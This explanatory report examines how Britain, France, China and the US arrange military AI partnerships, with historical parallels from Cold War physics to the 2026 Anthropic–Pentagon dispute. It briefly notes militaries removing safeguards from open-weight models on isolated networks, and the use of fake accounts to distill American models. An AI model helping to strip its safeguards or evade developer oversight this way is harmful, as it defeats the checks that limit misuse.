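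The government could avoid disputes with suppliers by training its own models or using open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. President Trump's July 2025 AI plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models. The Department could then keep and retrain a model without a developer's permission. But it would have to guard any secret weights itself, and export controls could do little about weights that were already public.

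Cost is the main obstacle to a government-built model. Open-weight models are cheaper, but section 1532 of the 2026 act bars the Department from using Chinese AI without a waiver, which rules out many of the best ones. No developer would be running the model, so the Department could remove its safeguards without anyone outside government noticing. This is a further objection for people who want companies to restrain the military.

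## How do Britain, France and China arrange these partnerships?

Chinese military units already build on open-weight models, and France plans to run a domestic developer's models on state hardware. Britain relies more on American companies.

| | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The Ministry of Defence, often with American integrators and cloud companies | The defence ministry, directly with Mistral | Military units, with state-owned companies, research institutes and private integrators |
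| Who holds the weights | Usually the developer or its cloud host, unless the model is open-weight | Models run on state infrastructure, but the ministry's right to alter them is not public | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| Who sets limits on use | The ministry's own policy, plus any terms the American developer imposes | The ministry. Any limits set by Mistral are not public | The state and the military |
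| What officials publish | Contract values, dates and some service targets | The agreement's length and who may use it | Many unclassified purchase notices, some of which have since gone offline |

### Britain's American suppliers

The Ministry of Defence's best-documented AI supplier is Palantir, an American integrator. In September 2025 John Healey, then defence secretary, signed a partnership with the company covering intelligence, decision support and targeting. According to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the two sides would look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years.

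A follow-on contract in December covers software for "live operational decision making" at several levels of classification, according to the Ministry of Defence's award notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025). The ministry values the contract at £240.6 million over three years from April 2026. TechRadar reported that the ministry awarded it without a competition, under an exemption for defence and security.

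The notice also lists performance measures that the ministry will report on every three months, including the platform's availability and how quickly Palantir responds to faults. Neither of these measures whether the system proposes the right targets. The government has not announced which language models Palantir's software uses in Britain, so British officers may depend on a developer that has no contract with their ministry.

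American developers also deal with the British government directly. In July 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with it that mentioned defence and security among possible uses of OpenAI's models, but the memorandum was not legally binding and involved no purchase. That September, Google won a Ministry of Defence contract, reportedly worth £400 million, for a secure cloud service.

Britain's Ministry of Defence has its own research body, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Its scientists are civil servants who do some military research themselves, and the laboratory pays companies and universities to do the rest. Dstl combines work that the United States divides between DARPA and the federally funded centres. It can also advise on commercial models without having a model of its own to sell.

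In February 2025 the British government said Dstl would help the AI Security Institute, its testing body for frontier models, assess the models' risks. The institute studies dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It and the National Cyber Security Centre were among the bodies behind the protective measures announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This work gives British officials more technical knowledge than most foreign buyers have. But the institute got its access to American models through voluntary agreements, and the White House has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers.

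### How far can Britain set terms?

Britain can decide how its own forces use AI. A 2022 policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and the Ministry of Defence can apply that rule whoever supplies the model. The ministry can also negotiate over price, service and where its data is stored. The government promises that under the Palantir partnership "data remains sovereign".

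But keeping the data in Britain does not guarantee continued access to the model. When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off for everyone. No clause in a British contract could have overruled that order. A foreign buyer therefore has to consider the policy of the developer's government as well as the developer's terms.

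Britain has started to buy some protection against dependence on particular AI suppliers. In December 2026 Arondite, a supplier to the ministry, won a £3.1 million contract to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). A second company, Doubleword, will receive £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure. Both companies keep the intellectual property they create. The state has also invested in Agon, a defence AI company, through two public funds, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). One of them, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, is roughly equivalent to In-Q-Tel.

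These are sensible steps, but the two December contracts together are worth about 2% as much as Palantir's. Being able to swap models helps only if an acceptable replacement exists. If every good alternative is American, a US export order could affect them all.

British critics worry more about oversight than about foreign control. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on contractors put human control at risk. The ministry may also know less about its own AI use than outsiders assume. In *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, Thomas (2026) reports that the ministry's reply to a freedom of information request showed that it keeps no central record of where staff use AI in policy documents and leaves individuals to check the output.

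### France and Mistral

France can buy from a domestic developer, Mistral, a Paris company that trains general-purpose models and publishes the weights of many of them. Mistral deals with the defence ministry through AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, AMIAD's director answers to the minister in an executive committee that the minister chairs, and the chief of the defence staff and the head of arms procurement are permanent members. This reporting line is more direct than the CDAO's has been since 2025.

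The French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a protocol on closer cooperation between AMIAD and Mistral in March 2025. Army Recognition reported that a three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December. It is open to the armed forces and to public bodies under the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the aerospace research office, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). A framework agreement normally sets terms for later orders, so it does not show how much these organisations have bought.

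Mistral said its products would run "on France's own infrastructure, ensuring full control over critical data and technologies", Marchandon reported. The company will also fine-tune models. This arrangement gives the ministry three advantages that Britain lacks. French forces could keep using an installed model if their connection to Mistral failed or the ministry fell out with the company. Military data need not leave state computers. The US government could not cut off a French model simply by sending an export order to an American developer.

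It is less clear how much the ministry could change a model by itself. It could retrain any model that Mistral has released under a permissive open licence, but to retrain the company's closed models it would need a right that the published information does not mention. It would still depend on Mistral for new versions, and France has no second developer of similar standing.

A French military system can use a French model and still depend on foreign suppliers. The military's classified supercomputer, Asgard, came from a partnership between the French telecoms company Orange and the American firm Hewlett Packard Enterprise. France also uses integrators. Airbus is working with AMIAD under a contract with the state's arms procurement agency for military information systems, according to Janes. If Airbus built a Mistral model into one of these systems, Mistral could lose the ability to see how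 it was used, as Anthropic did with Palantir.

France has said it will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, so the state itself has set at least one limit. It isn't publicly known whether Mistral asked for any others.

### What military-civil fusion means

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's policy of directing civilian technology to military use. In 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms manufacturers to make civilian goods. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence planning. Officials now use the phrase less in public, though their aims seem unchanged.

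One aim of China's policy is to make it easier for civilian companies to compete for military contracts, so much of the policy works through ordinary purchasing. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many unclassified purchases online, and researchers have used these notices to study what the PLA buys and from whom.

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. Such companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did.

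Established suppliers still win the larger contracts, even though new suppliers are numerous. Among the repeat winners, state-owned companies received $242.9 million, about 63% of the total value the researchers could establish, while companies without reported state ownership received $100.8 million. China Electronics Technology Group, a defence company, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

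"Private" is also a loose description of the 243 companies, because the researchers relied on what each company reported about itself and expected many to have indirect links to the state. This mix of suppliers is not entirely new, since an earlier CSET study identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. The requests show what military units wanted but not whether anyone delivered it. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers think the PLA describes sensitive needs openly because it wants to reach companies that have never worked for it. The documents are no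 longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the findings.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in the notices

Two studies found PLA procurement notices that name particular language models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of notices over six months for tools based on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open-weight models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Taiwan News reports that Reuters found only about a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek in 2025, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Cheung had seen. Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the procurement portal carries each day.

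The requests are quite specific. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In another, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under American export controls, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network with no internet connection.

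Cheung and Lau cite papers in which some Chinese military researchers warn that a compact DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and that its supporters had tested it on samples too small to trust. The notices document demand and some contracts, but they are poor evidence of how well the systems work or how widely units use them.

### Allegations and denials

American officials claim more than the notices show. The House Select Committee on China says DeepSeek is "now integrated" into PLA systems. In November 2026, that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also accused major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy the models' abilities.

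The two committees reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, several times. They had only "moderate confidence" that this showed a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and IANS noted that the report did not describe what the visitors discussed. A visit could lead to a contract, but it is much weaker evidence of one than an award notice.

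Alibaba has denied being a Chinese military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy. Zhipu said its addition to an American trade blacklist in January 2025 had no factual basis. DeepSeek and the Chinese defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military use, and Huawei declined to comment on its chips, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. One laboratory did request Nvidia's H100s, but the request does not show that it received them.

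A company's denial and a purchase notice can both be true, because the PLA can order a Qwen-based system from an integrator without buying anything from Alibaba. Similarly, Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models but told the House committees that they had not paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

### What gives a developer bargaining power?

Suppose a developer learns that an army is using its model to propose targets, and wants the army to stop. In Britain, an American developer that hosted the model could block the use or withdraw the service. The ministry could look for a replacement but would have few ways to compel a company whose staff and computers were mostly abroad.

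In France, Mistral probably could not switch off a copy of its model running on the ministry's computers, which would be the quickest way to enforce its terms. It could refuse to tune the model further or to supply the next one, and this gives it some leverage because the ministry has no equivalent French supplier. But being a domestic supplier also weakens Mistral's position, because it is under French law and the state is likely to matter more to it as a customer than the Pentagon does to OpenAI.

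DeepSeek might be unable to cut off the People's Liberation Army's access to its models, because the army could already have copied the weights to an isolated network and removed the safeguards. The company's early model licence banned military use, but since 2025 its main models have come with a standard open-source licence without that ban. Restoring the ban would change little, because DeepSeek could not see what happened on a military network. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the army had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model, although its licence prohibited military use.

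State authority would limit DeepSeek even if it kept its weights secret. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company that publicly refused the military could hardly expect a court to protect it the way Judge Lin protected Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling confirmed that the American government also has strong powers over suppliers, but a developer in the United States can argue its case in public and sometimes win.

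A buyer that uses an open-weight model must run and test it itself, and the developer may decide not to publish the next version. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, but the House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A British agency that had adopted a Chinese model could keep its copy but might not get a newer version.

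Open-weight models also weaken developers that keep their weights secret. A buyer with a good free alternative has less reason to accept a closed developer's restrictions, so the developer must offer enough extra quality or support to make them worthwhile. Refusing to supply a military also may not keep a developer's work out of that military's systems. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found cases in which military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

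## Do civilian partners restrain military priorities or take them on?

A civilian partner restrains the military if its objections lead the military to drop a use, delay it or add a check. Outsiders can look for refused uses, changed contract terms and withdrawals, then ask whether the military acted differently. A partner takes on military priorities if it loosens its policies or redirects its research to suit the military, exchanges staff with the armed forces, or comes to depend on their money.

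A civilian partner can both restrain military priorities and take them on. It may also loosen a policy without any pressure, because its leaders have changed their minds. Restraint is harder to observe than cooperation because companies usually announce their contracts, but nobody announces an operation that planners dropped.

### The dispute over Cold War physics

American physicists worked for the military on a large scale long before AI developers did. Kaiser (2020) says in *Cold War Classroom*, a lecture at MIT, that the military provided 96% of the funding for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954.

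The historian Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military funding changed what physicists studied. In his account, physicists felt free because they proposed their own projects, but the armed forces chose which proposals to pay for, and work on devices such as lasers flourished. Wang, in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, quotes Forman's view that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy". Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that military work had made physics more varied and that most physicists welcomed it, especially after the Korean War began. He also argued that they helped shape the government's agenda.

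The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows what physicists would have done with the same money from a civilian source. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) found that scientists who built military devices were also working on fundamental questions. Physics Today describes research by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who traced nonlinear optics to early-1960s hopes of shooting down missiles with lasers. Kevles could argue that this work produced a new branch of science, although Forman could reply that a military need prompted it.

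Wang's own example supports Kevles's view. In 1957 physicists at Stanford asked the government for a two-mile-long particle accelerator that would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. They justified it almost entirely by its value to physics and left officials to supply the Cold War reasons. They approached three agencies and privately preferred the Navy's research office, because it gave universities more freedom than the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower, who had questioned why the military was paying for such machines, asked Congress in 1959 for $100 million to build the accelerator.

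In 1969 a group of Stanford students collected about 100 of the university's defence contracts and compared each professor's description of the work with the sponsor's. The professors described broad scientific questions, while the sponsors described narrower military applications, according to Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*. The Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder".

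### What happened when universities withdrew

Two laboratories that worked largely for the military accounted for almost 70% of MIT's $176 million in research spending in fiscal 1969, according to Time's *Universities*. One of them, the Instrumentation Laboratory, was designing a guidance system for Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile with several warheads. Students protested, and a panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories but move them towards domestic and social problems.

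In October 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, said the laboratory would not renew its contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance. But the Defense Department supplied much of the laboratories' funding, and Johnson warned that MIT might have to cut its ties with them if it could not find enough funding for civilian work (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). The laboratory's founder, Charles Stark Draper, did not object to a new laboratory for urban problems but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" He also predicted that a shortage of civilian funds would drive researchers away (The Harvard Crimson, *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969).

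In May 1970 MIT announced that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory but keep Lincoln Laboratory. An MIT vice president described Lincoln's research as "not so close to the hardware" in The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. Disruption seems to have mattered more than persuasion. According to Bunk's book review *Speaking Truth to Power*, MIT's leaders began to consider the separation seriously only after students tried to storm the building.

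The Instrumentation Laboratory became an independent non-profit company, named after Draper, in 1973. Its annual report for 1979 listed guidance for cruise missiles and for Trident I, the missile that followed Poseidon. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* found that a third of its directors had ties to MIT and that more than 300 MIT students had worked or studied there in the previous year. The protesters had changed what MIT was formally responsible for, but the laboratory still supplied the armed forces.

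Much the same happened at Stanford after its academic senate banned most classified research in 1969. Leslie reports that 25 staff of one campus laboratory moved to the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), taking $800,000 of contracts with them, and that six others went into business for themselves. Stanford owned SRI and was about to sell it. A committee of staff and students had recommended selling it with a permanent ban on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency work, but the trustees sold it without one. Such a ban might have restrained the military more than the campus rule did, because it would have covered the institute the work was moving to.

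### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983, is a closer parallel to today's partnerships because its subject was AI. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years, more than its computing office had spent in the previous twenty. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the head of that office, Robert Kahn, wanted to advance computing in general, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed the Pentagon and Congress would pay only for military applications. The published plan therefore promised a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help manage naval battles.

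Computer scientists doubted the promises but welcomed the money, especially because it added to DARPA's existing research budget. One of them told a conference in 1985 that the programme was already a success because "we've got the money". A new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, objected that the research would lead to "killer robots". Its protest made the programme more credible inside the Pentagon.

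The researchers had accepted military goals, at least on paper, but those goals did not come from the armed forces. Cooper had devised the applications largely to win support, and Roland and Shiman think that neither he nor Kahn listened carefully to what the services wanted. The goals also changed repeatedly. According to *Computer technology*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, by the early 1990s the programme had merged into a government-wide effort on supercomputers and networks that had little to do with machine intelligence.

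Some of the programme's suppliers came to depend on government. Thinking Machines, which built the programme's best-known computers, sold 90% of them to federal agencies and defence contractors, and eventually went bankrupt. So military money could keep a company in business without giving the military much control over the direction of the research.

### Google leaves Project Maven and comes back

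In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the US Defense Department's drone imagery project. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew its contract. It then published AI principles, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion defence cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

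The protest changed Google's behaviour for years, but it had much less effect on the military. The Department continued Maven with other companies, and Palantir became its main software supplier. Losing Google's engineers may have slowed the project, but there is no public sign that the Department gave up a function or added a safeguard as a result.

Google gradually returned to defence work and won a share of a $9 billion cloud contract. In February 2025 it removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, later insisted the principles "haven't changed". This is hard to reconcile with the removal of an explicit promise, though Hassabis may have meant the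 broader commitments to human oversight and human rights, which Google still publishes.

OpenAI had moved in the same direction in January 2024, when it dropped its general ban on military use. It said the old wording might have ruled out work it considered beneficial, such as helping DARPA secure open-source software. That explanation is reasonable for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, but it did not suggest that OpenAI would agree two years later to supply its models for use on classified networks.

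OpenAI loosened its rules about 17 months before it received its 2025 award from the CDAO, and Google did so about five months before receiving its own. Income from those awards therefore cannot have caused the changes, although the hope of future contracts might have.

### The staff letters of 2026

Employees tried to restore some of these limits in 2026, when the Department was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked Google and OpenAI to "stand together" and refuse the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Nearly 900 employees of the two companies eventually signed it (Fortune, 2026). More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position (The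 Decoder).

In April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, asked the company's chief executive to reject all classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed its classified agreement anyway and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

Turner had spent two months working within DeepMind to prevent the agreement. He raised it with Dean over lunch, messaged the chief executive and drafted a framework for military work that, he says, nobody evaluated. According to Turner, senior managers had insisted beforehand that Google would not give in.

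*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) examines why Google's staff had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven and is not the article's author, said cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' leverage. She also said Google had made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement.

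The 2026 protest was also smaller. The 2018 petition drew nearly 5% of Google's workforce of about 85,000. The April 2026 letter reached about 1,000 signatures, roughly 0.5% of more than 180,000 employees, though the signatories included many people who build Google's models and would be expensive to replace.

Some employees resigned instead. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its agreement with the Department. A Google director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned over military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

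Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who left DeepMind the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its models. A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews all its public sector contracts through the same process, which includes its AI principles, and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns. Both statements appear in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the BBC's interviews.

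None of these protests is known to have changed how the military uses Google's models. They may have affected Google in less visible ways, such as by making recruitment harder.

### OpenAI's amendment and Anthropic's refusal

OpenAI's staff and customers had more success. Some users boycotted ChatGPT after the company's classified agreement of 27 February. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that covered purchased data about Americans and excluded the Department's intelligence agencies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported that the two sides had not formally signed the changes by the next day.

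This is the clearest case of public pressure changing a frontier developer's terms with the Department. Its practical effect is uncertain because the Department said it had never wanted to carry out mass surveillance, and if that was true, it gave up nothing it had planned to do. But the Department had just ended its talks with Anthropic over purchased data, so it probably did care about keeping the option.

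The amendment restricts only OpenAI's models, and in April the Department agreed to weaker terms with Google. The intelligence agencies that OpenAI excluded also had other suppliers. The National Security Agency, for example, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model that same month.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by refusing to sign. The Department formally replaced it within hours, but the actual switch took many months. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Biddle cites, US Central Command used Claude to identify targets in Iran after Hegseth ordered the military to stop using it. Anthropic's two restrictions did not forbid this targeting work, since people still approved the strikes.

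Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep Claude out of the war, and there is no public example of the military abandoning a surveillance programme or an autonomous weapon because of it. The refusal did force the Department to find replacements during a war and defend itself in two courts. The Department responded by signing up more suppliers, which will make the next refusal less disruptive.

The Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend is sceptical of the limits. She told Biddle that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced firm limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance long after they signed contracts to work on "autonomous systems". This criticism is fair of OpenAI, which published its limits only in 2026, but less so of Anthropic, which had applied its two restrictions to military customers for about two years before the dispute.

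### Does one refusal matter if rivals accept?

According to the substitution argument, a company that turns down military work only hands it to a competitor. MIT, Stanford and Google are evidence for this, because the military found another supplier each time, and sometimes the same people continued the work under a different employer. By May 2026, Fortune noted, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to those Anthropic had rejected.

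The argument is weaker when the replacement is worse, slower or more expensive. Commanders depended on Claude enough to keep using it after the ban, which suggests they did not consider the alternatives equal, at least at first. Even a few months' delay can matter if it covers a particular operation or gives Congress time to act. But the delay gets shorter as rival models improve and as the Department designs its systems to make models interchangeable.

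A joint refusal by several companies would be much harder to get around, which is why the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter addressed two of them at once. But each company does better if it accepts while its rivals refuse, because it wins their business. A formal agreement among competitors not to supply a customer might also break competition law. Even then, the Department could turn to open-weight models or try to compel a supplier under the Defense Production Act.

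The substitution argument also creates a problem for developers that justify accepting military work by saying a less careful rival would otherwise do it. If the Department can replace suppliers that easily, it can also replace a careful one that later objects. A supplier has influence from inside only while it is hard to replace, which is also when its refusal would matter most.

A refusal can also have effects beyond the contract. Anthropic's dispute prompted several bills in Congress, and the limits the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would apply whichever company supplied the model. Google's exit from Maven had no comparable result, although it led to the pledge the company kept for almost seven years.

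### How much do the developers depend on military money?

Forman's argument about physics rested partly on how few other sponsors physicists had. Frontier developers are in a very different position. The table compares how much they depend on their 2025 prototype awards with how much earlier partners depended on defence funding. For the developers, it shows what share of annual revenue the awards would represent if the Department spent the full $200 million ceiling in one year, and what share known commitments represent. The revenue figures come from the companies or, for OpenAI, from press reports.

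| Partner | Annual revenue or research funding | Military share |
|---|---|---|
| American academic physics, 1954 | Not given | 98% |
| SRI, 1965 | Not given | About 64% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $13 billion | 1.5% at the ceiling, 0.04% on known commitments |
| Anthropic, annual rate in February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% at the ceiling, 0.01% on known commitments |
| Google's parent, Alphabet, 2025 | About $400 billion | 0.05% at the ceiling, less than 0.001% on known commitments |

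These shares leave out sales through integrators and Google's defence cloud work, so the true figures are higher, but they would have to be many times higher to resemble SRI's. SRI shows how such dependence can develop. According to Leslie, it began in 1946 as a commercial research institute meant to help the regional economy, but lost money until a new director pursued military contracts. Its contract revenue grew fivefold within a few years.

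xAI is an exception among the developers because it now belongs to SpaceX, a major military contractor. In April 2025 the Space Force gave SpaceX launch work worth an expected $5.9 billion. A quarrel over an AI model could therefore put a much larger business at risk, which may help to explain why xAI accepted the Department's terms early, although its leaders may simply agree with them.

For the other developers, the government's power to exclude a supplier matters more than the money it pays them. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times the ceiling of its award. Most of that money would have come from private customers. A developer with almost no military income can therefore still have a strong financial reason to accept the Department's terms.

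The military also has less need to redirect research through funding than it did in physics. A physicist had to choose between building a laser and studying something else. A general-purpose model can be used to plan a school timetable or an air campaign with little change, so the Department can benefit from research that a developer was going to do anyway. If developers take on military priorities, the effects are more likely to appear in their usage policies, their filters and how often their models refuse requests than in their choice of research.

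### Executives in uniform

People also move between the two sides. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. Their part-time unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology. Three days after the ceremony, the Department of Defense announced OpenAI's prototype award.

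The Army said the four would not work on matters involving their employers, and there is no evidence that Weil's commission influenced the award. The Army's reason for the unit is sensible. It lacks senior people who have built large software products, and few such people would leave their companies to serve full time.

Critics worry that an executive who also serves as an Army officer may become reluctant to oppose the Army when the company discusses military work, and may recommend solutions that resemble the products the executive knows. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep an officer out of a particular contract, but they can do little about the officer's general outlook.

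People have also moved from the military to AI developers. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Someone with that background might help the company recognise a bad military request, or might make such requests seem normal. The engineers OpenAI can send to military headquarters might similarly have either effect.

### The case for restraint from inside

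Before signing its classified agreement, OpenAI argued that it could protect its limits better by taking part. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes a plan to keep improving the company's monitoring based on real use. Researchers with security clearances would follow how the military used the models and advise the government on risks. They would understand the models' faults far better than most officers, and their warnings may achieve more than a public protest if the officers trust them as colleagues.

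History offers some support for this. After Sputnik, Eisenhower set up a committee of scientists in the White House to advise him, and Wang notes that they supported a ban on nuclear tests despite the hostility of the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman. Many had spent years on military research, which gave their advice weight. But they advised the president directly and had no product to sell, whereas OpenAI's researchers would work for a supplier and depend on the Department for access.

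No public example shows a frontier developer's staff stopping a military use from inside. Such a case might well be classified, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic have a documented success in working together on safety, but there the government helped to restrain the public's use of a model rather than the military's.

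### The case for leaving it to elected government

The Department holds that elected leaders, not companies, should limit what the military does with AI. This argument applies whoever is in office. People who approve of Anthropic's limits under one president might object if a company used the same power to block a policy they supported under the next. The staff who sign letters are not accountable to voters, and some of them, like Liguori, are not American citizens.

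A similar argument arose at Stanford in the 1960s. Frederick Terman, who had built up its engineering school, and William Rambo, who ran its electronics laboratories, defended classified research as a matter of academic freedom. They said that if professors were free to refuse military work, others must be free to accept it.

This view is most persuasive against limits that a supplier hides or adds after signing, because officials cannot plan around them. It is less persuasive against a company that states its conditions in advance, since the government can still buy elsewhere. Employees who resign claim even less say over public policy, because they decide only what they themselves will do. Elected government also includes Congress, whose members may want stricter limits than the president does.
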